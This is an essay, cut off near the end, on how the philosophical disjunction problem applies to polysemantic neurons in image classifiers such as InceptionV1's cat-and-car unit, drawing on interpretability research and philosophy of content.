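# What a Neuron That Fires for Both Cats and Cars Represents: The Disjunction Problem and Polysemantic Neurons

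## What is the disjunction problem?

The disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind concerns inner states, such as the firing of a group of brain cells, that more than one kind of thing can cause. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but occasionally occurs when a fox is. Most people would say that the state means "dog" and that the fox caused a mistake. The problem is to explain why the state means "dog" rather than "dog or fox", since on the "dog or fox" reading there was no mistake. The name comes from logic, where an "or" statement is called a disjunction.

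A version of the same question comes up in research on artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current image recognition and language software. Some units in these networks respond strongly to unrelated things. The best-known case is a unit in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier (a program that labels photographs), that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. What that unit represents, if anything, depends partly on what it takes for any physical state to represent something. Philosophers had worked on that question for decades before anyone examined InceptionV1.

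### Content, vehicle and error

In philosophy, the content of a mental state is what the state is about, and it determines what would make the state accurate or inaccurate. The thought that blossoms are forming is about blossoms, and it is true if blossoms are forming and false if they are not. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. The same vehicle can have different contents in different systems, as the letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German. Causal theorists usually suppose that the vehicle of a thought is the firing of some neuron or set of neurons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*.

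Misrepresentation happens when a state occurs with a content that does not fit the situation, as when a fox triggers a state that means "dog". A theory of content has to allow for this because thoughts can be false and still keep their content. In this respect they are like the sentence "Colleen has measles", which means the same thing even when Colleen is well. Smoke means fire, and certain spots mean measles, in a different sense that does not allow for error. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire.

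Many philosophers therefore hold that a state can represent only if it can also misrepresent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes. For example, a state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same condition to neural networks. Its example is a network that compares two shapes and almost always answers correctly. When the network gets a pair wrong, it is natural to say that part of it misrepresents the shapes as the same, and that this helps explain the wrong label.

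### The simplest causal theory

Contrary to an old idea, resemblance does not determine what pictures and thoughts are about. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera. Examples like this one, which goes back to the philosopher Dennis Stampe, led a number of people in the 1970s and 1980s to explain representation by causation instead. On this view, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them.

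In its simplest form, the theory is that an inner state, "X", means a kind of thing in the world, X, just in case Xs cause "X"s. The explanation may not use meaning, intention or any similar notion, since those are what it is supposed to explain. For example, we can't explain why a state means dog by saying that its owner uses it to think about dogs.

Suppose that dogs cause a state that ought to mean "dog", but a fox seen at a distance on a dark night causes it too. This should count as mistaking a fox for a dog. But the theory equates the content of the state with whatever causes it, so the content is "dog or fox" and the state is true. A papier-mâché dog, a dose of LSD, an electrode in the right place, or somebody asking "What kind of animal is named Fido?" might each set off the same state, and each time the theory adds the new cause to the content. Every apparent error becomes a correct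 response to a slightly wider category, so the state is never false.

The best-known form of the disjunction problem comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). States of type R usually occur because of situations of type S, but some, which Fodor calls "wild", occur because of situations of type T. On a causal theory, only correlation determines what R represents, and R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone. The theory therefore gives no grounds for calling the wild states errors. Suppose a state occurs 100 times, 97 times because of a dog and 3 times because of a fox. "Dog" fits 97 of the occurrences and "dog or fox" fits all 100, so a rule that picks the best-fitting content will always pick the disjunction.

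Fodor also thought the problem did not depend on any one formulation of the theory. If S causes R, then S must actually be the case, because something merely possible cannot cause anything. So if S is also what R means, R is true. The theory uses a single condition to determine both what a state means and whether it is correct. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's semantics, also lists the converse difficulty that many cats never cause anybody's "cat" state. But an unnoticed cat does not threaten the possibility of error as the fox does.

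The obvious repair is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, with good light, a short distance and nothing in the way. People rarely take foxes for dogs under those conditions, so foxes drop out of the content. Fodor had two replies. First, if only dogs in good light count, it is not clear why the state means "dog" and not "dog in good light". Second, even if it means "dog" in good light, something still has to explain why it means the same thing at night, when it could just as well mean "dog or fox". A causal theorist can't simply assume that the meaning stays the same, however obvious that seems, and has to explain why it does without appealing to meaning.

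Fodor still thought some form of causal theory was the best hope available, and a few years later he proposed his own solution, asymmetric dependence, on which foxes trigger the state only because dogs do. Other philosophers have appealed to functions, which a state might get from natural selection or from learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these approaches is generally accepted, and the recurring complaint is that they tacitly assume the meaning they are supposed to explain. In a blog post called *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher recounts hearing from three colleagues with ties to Rutgers University that nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem. The philosopher thought the theories had made real progress without solving everything, but did not claim that they had solved this problem. This was one conversation, so it may not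 reflect what philosophers think in general.

### The dog or its image on the retina

The disjunction problem is easy to confuse with the problem of distal content, which is whether a state represents a distant object or that object's effect on the sense organ. When a dog causes the "dog" state, light from the dog forms an image on the retina, and the image causes the state just as much as the dog does. So why does the state mean "dog" and not "dog-shaped image on the retina"? Better light doesn't settle this, because the image is there whenever the dog is. For people, behavior offers at least some evidence. Somebody who sees a chair walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if the state were about a pattern of light. An image classifier doesn't offer this kind of evidence. Its only input is a grid of pixel values, and its unit might be about cats or about pixel patterns typical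 of cat photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) presents both problems as difficulties for claims about what AI models represent. They are independent, because settling whether the unit is about cats, cars or both doesn't settle whether it is about pixel patterns or the things themselves, and vice versa. Below, "cat" can stand for either cats or cat-like pixel patterns.

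### Neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. If the total is above zero, the neuron outputs it, and otherwise it outputs zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − t)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, t is the threshold, and the output is the neuron's activation. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" or "responds strongly" when its activation is high, but the activation is only a number, not an electrical spike as in a brain. Inputs with positive weights raise the activation, and inputs with negative weights lower it. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on a "floppy ear" input, 1 on a "snout" input and −2 on a "wheel" input, with a threshold of 0.5. An ear at 0.8 and a snout at 0.7 give an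 activation of 1.0. Adding a wheel at 1 lowers the total to −1.0, so the activation is zero.

A layer is a set of neurons that all take the previous layer's outputs as input. The first layer takes the pixels, and the final layer gives a score for each possible label. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the layers of InceptionV1 in detail. They found neurons that respond to edges and curves in the early layers, and neurons for things like dog heads and wheels in later ones. The weights between layers often made sense too. For instance, a car neuron had connections that favoured windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

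Training sets those weights, which start out random. The training program runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the scores with the correct label, and changes every weight slightly in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with an enormous number of other photographs. The program measures the error at the final layer, and no step assigns a job to a neuron in the middle, so there is no design document in which to look up what such a neuron is for.

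Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated inputs, and their example is the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dog heads whether they face left or right, but it does not count as polysemantic because those are two views of one sort of thing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists polysemantic neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in another image classifier, ResNet50. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy terriers. A third responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, which is a less clear case because a clock and a combination lock are both round dials with marks around the edge.

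"Polysemantic" comes from the Greek for "many meanings", which is unfortunate because the definition is only about responses. We can observe that a neuron responds to both cats and cars, but the claim that it has two meanings is a theory about content and needs an argument.

### Foxes and cars

The cat-and-car neuron differs from the dog-and-fox case in how the second cause triggers the response. A fox triggers the state rarely and by mistake, because it looks like a dog in bad light, so its effect depends on the state's response to dogs. Cars do not trigger the neuron by looking like cats. Olah and colleagues found that it responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, and not to some subtle feature that these share. Because cats and cars each trigger the neuron regularly and independently, better light would not stop it from responding to cars, as it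 stops the state from responding to foxes.

With the fox, everyone knows what the answer should be and that "dog or fox" is wrong, and the difficulty is to find a theory that gives the right answer. With the neuron, it isn't obvious that "cat or car" is wrong, or that the neuron is mistaken in firing for either cats or cars. Philosophers had noticed that such cases were possible. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, argued that two or more ordinary properties may each have their own lawful connection to a single symbol.

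The neuron may have a single content, "cat or car", which any cat or any car would satisfy. It may instead have two separate contents, "cat" and "car", much as the word "bat" has two meanings. Or it may have no content when taken by itself.

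## What does the cat-and-car neuron respond to?

The cat-and-car neuron is unit 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e layer, and researchers usually write it as 4e:55. The network applies the same weights at every position in a photograph, so the unit is a grid of identical neurons, each taking its input from a different patch. A patch containing a cat's leg can therefore activate the unit even when the cat's face is outside that patch.

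Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described the unit in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Their main method starts with an image of random noise and gradually changes its pixels to raise the neuron's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. One such image may show only one of the things a neuron responds to, so they made several at once and penalized similarity between them. For the cat-and-car neuron, unit 55, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. They also collected the photographs that activated the unit most, and concluded that it responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

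Three years later, Olah and colleagues listed cat legs but not foxes among the things the neuron responds to, and it is not clear why. Optimised images don't show actual animals, so we can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to foxes or only to cats that came out looking like foxes.

The two methods make up for some of each other's faults. Photographs show what activates the neuron in ordinary use, but a photograph contains many things besides the one that matters. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation, except for side effects of the method. For example, *Feature Visualization* reports that the penalty for similarity can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. This is a problem here because eyes are part of the evidence for the cat face.

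### Could cats and cars have something in common?

Olah and colleagues claim that cats and cars share no property that sets off the neuron. If the two did share one, the neuron would be responding to a single kind of thing, and there would be little to explain.

Apparently unrelated things that activate a neuron sometimes share a property. In *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image for another unit, mixed4a 143, looked like the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of images suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur. Someone who knew only that dogs and a spoon activated the unit might have called it polysemantic.

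In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) suspected that some neurons in language models only look polysemantic because they respond to a word with two meanings, such as "bank". They tested this by comparing pairs of sentences in nine models, using 407 such words. Pairs that used the same word in different senses activated more of the same neurons than pairs that expressed the same meaning in different words. For neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word. All of these inputs contained words with several meanings, so the figure doesn't apply to text in general. When they corrected the score, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, lost the label. They consider this a lower bound, but it suggests that a hidden common feature explains some cases but not most.

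Unit 55 also responds to cat legs, which have nothing like eyes on them. This is evidence against the obvious guess that the neuron responds to both cats and cars because eyes and headlights are pairs of bright, round shapes. If that guess were right, two bright discs on a plain background should activate the neuron, and a car with its headlights painted over should not. A better explanation would have to cover faces, legs and shiny bodywork without also covering many of the other things in the dataset.

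The optimised images are also evidence against a common feature. The penalty makes the images differ from one another, but removing a property that the neuron depends on would lower its activation, so any such property should appear in all of them, as fur texture did for unit 143. Olah and colleagues reported no such property for unit 55, which makes an easily visible one unlikely. There could still be one that people wouldn't notice. Neurons can be sensitive to such properties, since the same optimisation method, without constraints, produces noisy patterns that activate neurons strongly but that people can't recognise as anything.

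The published case for unit 55 rests on optimised images and photographs, but better tests exist. Olah and colleagues used these as only the first two of seven arguments that certain neurons in an earlier layer detect curves. They also drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started, examined the weights going in and out, and rebuilt the detectors by setting weights by hand. For unit 55, the incoming weights would probably be the most informative evidence. If there is a hidden common feature, some neurons in the previous layer should fire for both cats and cars and feed into unit 55. If there isn't, it should receive separate connections from neurons for things like eyes and fur and from neurons for things like windows and bodywork.

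Cats and cars trivially share the properties of pushing the neuron's weighted sum above its threshold and of being a cat or a car. So the claim that they share nothing has to mean that they share no relevant property we could describe without listing the cases or mentioning the neuron. I think that is probably right, though the evidence is weaker than the claim's confident wording suggests.

### Do the cat's face and legs count separately?

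A cat's face and a cat's leg look nothing alike, but they are parts of the same animal. So the neuron responds to either two things (cats and cars) or three (cat faces, cat legs and cars), depending on how finely we describe them.

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty with Inception V3, a later version of the network. They took the 100 images that most activated a neuron and grouped them by how similar the whole layer's activations were. Two groups counted as separate only if the distance between them exceeded a chosen threshold. One neuron responded to apples and to sports, and its images fell into two well-separated groups. Another responded to general underwater scenes and to scuba divers, and its images formed two groups at one threshold but merged at a higher one.

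The cat's face and legs may well be like the coral and the divers. Nothing in the neuron sets the threshold for counting them as one thing or two, so whether it responds to two things or three may depend only on how finely we choose to divide them. But no sensible division groups car fronts with cat legs, so the neuron responds to at least two unrelated things. "Cat" may also be too narrow a category, since the legs in the optimised images are simply furry, and many animals have furry legs.

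### Dog heads and car detectors

Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 builds a neuron that detects dog heads facing either way. Over three layers, one chain of neurons detects left-facing heads and a mirror-image chain detects right-facing ones, and each chain inhibits the other. A final neuron then takes positive input from both. Its weights for the two cases cover regions that extend in different directions, so the snouts end up at the same point.

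If we only list what makes it fire, this neuron is as disjunctive as unit 55. Olah and colleagues call any neuron that responds to several cases "multifaceted", and call it polysemantic when those cases are unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to work on multifaceted neurons from 2016, and notes that neuroscientists have a similar notion called mixed selectivity. Whether two cases are unrelated is partly a human judgment. For example, we have the term "dog head" for the first neuron's causes, but no term that covers cats and cars.

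The other circuit starts with the neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars from their windows and wheels. It doesn't seem to respond to anything else. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This can't be because cars and dogs were too hard to tell apart, since the network already had a clean car signal. Olah and colleagues think the arrangement saves neurons, and that it works because cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still recover which one was present.

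The dog-head neuron combines two cases that later layers can treat alike, whereas the car circuit mixes the car signal with dog signals, even though later layers need to tell cars and dogs apart. Unit 55 looks more like the car circuit. But this is a guess from what it responds to, because it is in a later layer than the neurons in the car circuit and the two articles don't trace its connections.

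### How researchers measure polysemanticity

Looking at pictures doesn't scale to thousands of neurons. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose an automatic score and apply it to the image classifier ResNet-50. For each neuron, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, converts each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and an algorithm sorts the lists into between two and five groups. Three scores then measure:

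- how well separated the groups are
- how well they line up with the dataset's own labels
- how clearly each group matches one description out of 1,602 rather than a runner-up

Gupta and Kumar rescale each score against a random baseline, so that chance gives 0.5 and a strong result approaches 1. The index is the product of the three rescaled scores, so one low score lowers the index, and a neuron at chance on all three gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

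A randomly chosen real neuron outscored a randomly chosen baseline neuron 98.7% of the time in the last block of ResNet-50 and 94.0% of the time in the block before it. (One sentence of the paper gives 0.599 for the last block, but this looks like a misprint, since the results table has 0.987.) Scores were generally higher in the last block, where most of the high-scoring neurons had two or three groups. One of these neurons responded to column-like shapes and to foliage.

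However, Gupta and Kumar produce the baseline for the first score by rotating all 50 lists of numbers together. A rotation leaves the distances between the lists unchanged, so the groups should be exactly as well separated as before, and it's hard to see how this score could distinguish real neurons from the baseline perfectly, as they report. The third score depends heavily on the text model. When they swapped it for another, the new scores had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the original ones.

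They also tested whether the groups matter causally. For 10 high-scoring neurons, they replaced the patch that activated the neuron most with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it, and so did a patch from the same neuron's other group. The last result is odd, because a neuron that responds to both groups should still respond when a patch from one replaces a patch from the other. The drop may only mean that the new patch activated the neuron less than the original, which was the strongest in its image, or that it fitted badly into its new surroundings. To tell whether the neuron still responded, we would need to know whether the activation stayed high or fell to the level that an irrelevant patch produces. The test supports the claim that each group contains something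 the neuron responds to, but it is weak evidence for a two-way response.

The index also can't detect a hidden common feature. It finds groups that CLIP places far apart, but those groups might still share a property that only the neuron is sensitive to.

There is no good overall figure for how common polysemantic neurons are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes them as widespread but gives no percentage. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed in one late layer. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most active for positive film reviews in the IMDB dataset with the 30% most active for negative ones, and found an overlap of more than 60%. But two random sets of that size would share about 30% of their members, and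 praise and criticism of films are related.

The number also depends on the definition of a polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to both concepts and changing its activation affects the network's behaviour for both. Unit 55 clearly responds strongly to both cats and cars, but the images and photographs don't show whether changing its activation has that effect.

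### Why polysemantic neurons form

The usual explanation is that a network may do better at its task by tracking more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. This does little harm if each feature is rare, because two features that share a neuron will seldom be present together. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how training rewards this kind of sharing, known as superposition, and notes that polysemanticity has other causes.

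Another cause is chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incidental polysemanticity* that the random weights at the start of training make some neurons respond very slightly more than others to a given feature. Training amplifies these differences. If it also favours having few active neurons, the neuron that started with the strongest response tends to become the only one representing the feature. Sometimes the same neuron has the strongest initial response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, and may end up representing both.

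With n features and m neurons, the chance that two particular features start out with the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1) / 2m

If 1,000 features are assigned at random to 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features are expected to share a neuron, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Bringing that number below one would take roughly 500,000 neurons. So adding neurons might fix a shortage of neurons fairly quickly, but the number needed to avoid accidental sharing grows with the square of the number of features.

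Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network and found that some of these collisions did last. In their network, two features can share a neuron only if one makes its activation positive and the other makes it negative. Cats and cars both raise the activation of unit 55, so they can't be sharing it in that way. The researchers suggest that features might also share a neuron if they never occur in the same context, which would fit cats and cars better. A commenter objected that the training data never contained two features at once, and predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply if it did. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that somebody should test the prediction. In a later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, they found that noise in the neurons can also cause polysemanticity.

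A third explanation, which requires neither a shortage nor an accident, is that features don't line up with single neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a network can have polysemantic neurons for this reason even if it stores features without any overlap. Suppose one neuron's activation is cat + car and another's is cat − car. Both respond to both features, but half the sum of the activations gives cat exactly, and half the difference gives car. This requires negative activations, so it can't fully explain neurons like unit 55, whose activations are never below zero.

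Nobody knows which cause is most common in large networks, and Barez and colleagues warn that polysemantic neurons aren't proof of a shortage of neurons. The car circuit is some evidence for a shortage in InceptionV1, since the kind of accident Lecomte and colleagues describe would put the car feature on one neuron instead of spreading it over many.

### A network with two neurons

Because nobody has traced unit 55's connections, it's useful to have an example in which everything is known. The two-neuron network has three inputs, c for cat, k for car and d for dog. Each is 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if not. Two neurons, N and M, have to carry all three features:

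N = ReLU(c + k)
M = ReLU(d + k)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the max(0, …) step in the formula for a neuron's activation, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0.

N responds to cats and cars, like a simplified unit 55 without the legs. M responds to dogs and cars, like the dog detectors that share the car signal in InceptionV1. A later layer then has three readouts, one for each feature:

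cat = ReLU(N − M)
dog = ReLU(M − N)
car = ReLU(N + M − 1)

| Input | N | M | cat readout | dog readout | car readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat only (c = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car only (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog only (d = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every readout is correct for all three inputs. A cat activates only N, a dog activates only M, and a car activates both. The −1 in the car readout stops it from firing when only one neuron is active. For an empty picture, all values are 0.

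The readouts depend on ReLU. Without it, the cat readout would give −1 for a dog. Another weighted sum, 1 − M, gives the right answer for all three inputs in the table, but it wrongly indicates a cat when the picture is empty. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap between ReLU and linear readouts for two rare features stored in a single dimension. With ReLU, the error in reading them back becomes negligible as the features get rarer, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

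This network is simpler than InceptionV1 in that c and k are separate inputs, so N cannot be responding to a hidden feature that cats and cars share. N is polysemantic by construction. It is 1 for a cat and 1 for a car, so you can't tell from N alone which is in the picture. N and M together identify what is in the picture if it contains only one of the three things, but not if it contains both a cat and a dog.

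## How do "cat or car", two contents and no content differ?

Suppose the cat-and-car neuron fires for a photograph of a car. On the disjunctive answer, the firing means "a cat or a car is present". The neuron's firing for a photograph of a cat has this same single content, which is true if a cat, a car or both are present and false otherwise.

On the ambiguity answer, the neuron has two contents, "cat" and "car", and each firing has one or the other, much as each use of the word "bank" is about either money or rivers. The firing for the parked car is true if it means "car" and false if it means "cat". The answer is incomplete without an explanation of what determines which one it means.

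If the firing has no content, it is neither true nor false. It may be a step in a causal process that represents nothing. Or it may be part of a larger pattern that does have content, as the letter "b" is part of the word "bat" without being about bats.

The disjunctive answer and the ambiguity answer are incompatible, although "the neuron represents cats and cars" sounds like a summary of both. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, explain why with a state that means "red or left". That state is correct about something green moving left, while a state that means "red" is not. So a state that means "red or left" does not also mean "red", and if unit 55 means "cat or car", it does not also mean "cat".

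### "Bank" and "parent"

Saka (2006), in *Ambiguity and the Representation Problem*, tried two ways of writing ambiguity as a kind of disjunction and rejected both. On such an account, "bank" would apply to financial institutions or to slopes beside rivers.

The "or" can go inside the meaning, so that something is a bank if and only if it is a financial institution or a slope. This covers the right objects, but it makes "bank" a general word, with one meaning that covers two kinds of thing. "Parent" is also general, since a parent is a mother or a father, and nobody thinks "parent" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) adds that anyone can introduce a word with a disjunctive meaning. If we define a "catcar" as anything that is a cat or a car, the word has one meaning, though an odd one.

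The "or" can also go outside the content, so that either "bank" means a financial institution or "bank" means a slope. This would be true even if "bank" meant only a financial institution, and someone might say it if they thought the word had one meaning but didn't know which. People who say that a neuron "represents cats or cars" could mean that its content is "cat or car", or that either it represents cats or it represents cars, but neither of these would make the neuron ambiguous.

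Linguists have tests for telling ambiguous words from general ones. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true if the speaker is pointing at a riverside. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true, even though some aunts are mothers' sisters and others are fathers' sisters. Another test applies a single use of a word to two things. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" has to mean "not dark" and "not heavy" at the same time.

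These tests are hard to apply to a neuron because they rely on speakers noticing a contradiction or a joke, and no part of InceptionV1 can do that. We could ask whether a single firing would be both true and false of the same photograph, which is close to Saka's test for sentences. But to answer that for a photograph of a cat, we'd already need to know whether the firing means "cat or car" or has "cat" and "car" as separate meanings.

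### What settles which content a firing has?

Suppose we drop the "or" and say that the neuron's firing is true if and only if a cat is present, and also true if and only if a car is present. Then a cat is present if and only if a car is, which is absurd. Saka credits Kathryn Parsons with first stressing this problem for words, in 1973. To avoid it, the ambiguity answer has to give contents to particular firings, not to the neuron in general.

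The obvious way to assign these contents, by the cause of each firing, rules out error just as the simplest causal theory does, because it is the same theory applied to one firing at a time. A firing caused by a cat would always mean "cat", and a firing caused by a car would always mean "car".

Other neurons might instead settle what a neuron represents on a given occasion. In the two-neuron network, where N responds to cats and cars and M to dogs and cars, N's firing could mean "cat" when M is silent and "car" when M is firing. Listeners also use context to interpret "she rowed to the bank", but there the word "rowed" helps them find out which meaning the speaker intended, and "bank" has both meanings whatever the context. The word "I", by contrast, has a single meaning, roughly "the person speaking", which picks out different people depending on who speaks. If M's activity determines N's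 content by a fixed rule, N is more like "I" than like "bank". It's also hard to see why the content would then belong to N, and not to N and M together.

Another difficulty is that one use of a word can have two meanings at once. Saka's example is an old slogan for Morton salt, "When it rains, it pours", which is both a proverb about troubles and a claim that the salt flows in damp weather. Similarly, a picture can contain both a cat and a car. N's activation is then 2, and there is no more reason to say that the firing is about the cat than that it is about the car. A defender of the ambiguity answer needs to either allow for puns or explain what such a firing means.

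### Is "polysemantic" the wrong word?

Linguists distinguish two ways a word can have several meanings. In polysemy, according to a standard definition quoted in Liu's *Polysemy and Philosophy* (2025), one word form has several related senses. For example, a person can be healthy, and a diet is healthy because it makes people healthy. In homonymy, the meanings are unrelated, as with the two meanings of "bank".

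By that standard, if unit 55 has two contents, it is homonymous, like "bank". A neuron that responded only to cat faces and cat legs would more plausibly be polysemous, though it might just mean "cat". The distinction isn't sharp even for words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats polysemy as ambiguity between closely related meanings, and notes that many cognitive linguists see no principled place to draw the line.

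Calling the neuron homonymous would still assume that it has two meanings. Whether it is instead "monosemantic" depends on what counts as a single feature. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* defines a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature determines whether it activates strongly. If being a cat or a car counts as a single feature, unit 55 is monosemantic. Researchers would find that perverse because they assume that a feature can't be an arbitrary disjunction, but the definition doesn't include that restriction.

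### Combining "cat or car" with "dog or car"

The two-neuron network lets us check whether disjunctive contents would explain anything. Let N's firing mean "cat or car" and M's firing mean "dog or car". Let zero activation mean the opposite, so that M's silence means "neither dog nor car".

When N ("cat or car") and M ("dog or car") both fire, together they mean "car, or both cat and dog", because a car makes both contents true by itself, and without one, N's content requires a cat and M's requires a dog. When N fires and M doesn't, there is no dog or car, so a cat must have made N fire.

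| Which neurons fire | What the contents jointly imply | Pictures that produce this |
|---|---|---|
| N and M | car, or both cat and dog | every picture with a car, and a cat with a dog |
| N only | cat, and neither dog nor car | a cat alone |
| M only | dog, and neither cat nor car | a dog alone |
| neither | no cat, dog or car | an empty picture |

The implied content is true for all eight combinations of cat, car and dog, so two vague statements can have a precise consequence.

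The car readout, ReLU(N + M − 1), is above zero exactly when both neurons fire. Their contents then support only "car, or both cat and dog", so the readout goes beyond what they support. It is usually right because inputs with a cat and a dog but no car are rare, and it wrongly gives "car" when one occurs. Disjunctive contents therefore explain both why the readout works and where it fails.

They explain the cat readout less completely. ReLU(N − M) gives 1 for a cat alone, as expected from the table. It also gives 1 for a cat with a car, when N is 2 and M is 1, even though the table's entry for that picture is only "car, or both cat and dog". This happens because the readout uses how strongly each neuron fires, not just whether it fires. N reaches 2 only if a cat and a car are both present, so "cat or car" is too weak a content for that activation. We could give each level its own content,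 so that 0 means "neither", 1 means "exactly one of cat and car", and 2 means "both". This works because the inputs are always 0 or 1. In a real network, activations vary continuously, and a middling value might come from a clear view of a cat or a poor view of a car.

The network is also evidence against the view that every firing means both "cat" and "car". A picture that shows only one car makes both neurons fire, so on that view they would together represent a cat, a car and a dog.

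But the ambiguity answer is also consistent with the network. If N and M each mean "car" when they fire together, and N means "cat" and M means "dog" when they fire alone, both neurons are right about every picture of a single thing. A picture of a cat with a dog makes both fire, so on this answer both are wrong. If N instead means "cat or car" and M means "dog or car", both neurons are right about that picture and the readout is wrong.

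The derivation is also compatible with N having no content. It would still work if we replaced "N's firing means 'cat or car'" with "N fires only if there is a cat or a car", which is a fact about the wiring. We reason from the two statements to a conclusion, while the network only adds and subtracts. So the derivation shows that "cat or car" is a coherent content that would fit N's role, but not that N has it.

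### Is "cat or car" too unnatural to be a content?

One objection to the disjunctive answer is that cats and cars don't belong together. If you learn that one cat purrs, you can expect other cats to purr, but you learn nothing about cars. Philosophers call properties like being a cat "natural" and contrast them with artificial ones like "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. If only natural properties can be contents, "cat or car" can't be one.

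In the comments on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Dan Ryder defended a restriction of this kind. His main example was the worry that a state about rabbits might instead be about rabbit parts that are still attached to each other. He thought this worry disappears if we assume that some ways of describing the world are better suited to causal explanation than others. The best explanation of why an object-tracking system exists involves objects, just as the best explanation of an electron's motion involves protons and not undetached parts of protons. He thought the same went for grue and for disjunctive properties. He called this "a modicum of realist metaphysics" and admitted that opponents could accuse him of assuming what he needed to prove, but he replied that they would end up denying that there is any objective way to divide up the world. In the same discussion, Daniel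 Weiskopf thought that progress would require very strong, arguably non-naturalistic assumptions about which properties can be contents.

However, people do seem to have disjunctive concepts. Saka argues that "parent" is one, since children learn "mother" and "father" first. His other example, "governing category", is better, because mothers and fathers obviously have something in common. "Governing category" is a technical term from Noam Chomsky's grammar. Its definition covers two kinds of phrase, noun phrases and sentences, and linguists had no unified description of the two. Students who learned the term could still think about governing categories. They may have built the concept out of two they already had, but N would be built in a similar way, because the network computes it from separate inputs for cats and cars.

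It's also not clear that explanation favours "cat" over "cat or car". If the question is why N fires when it does, "because there is a cat" leaves out the firings caused by cars, while "because there is a cat or a car" covers every case. But each particular firing is caused by a cat or by a car, and the disjunction may only be our summary of the two. I think the objection has some force, but not enough to rule out disjunctive contents altogether.

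Even if the objection succeeds, it only rules out the disjunctive answer, and the neuron could still be ambiguous or have no content. The objection is less useful in the case philosophers started with, because dogs and foxes belong to the same biological family, which makes "dog or fox" much closer to a natural category than "cat or car".

### Ramsey and the mere detector

The philosopher William Ramsey came to doubt that neural networks represent anything while he was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, in the mid-1980s. Researchers there were building neural network models of the mind, and he kept asking how the units functioned as representations. People often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

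Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) turned this question into the job description challenge. Anyone who says that a physical state is a representation has to explain what it does in the system that makes it one. A theory of content doesn't explain this, because it assumes that the state is a representation and tells us only what it is about. So Ramsey's question comes before the choice between "cat or car" and two contents.

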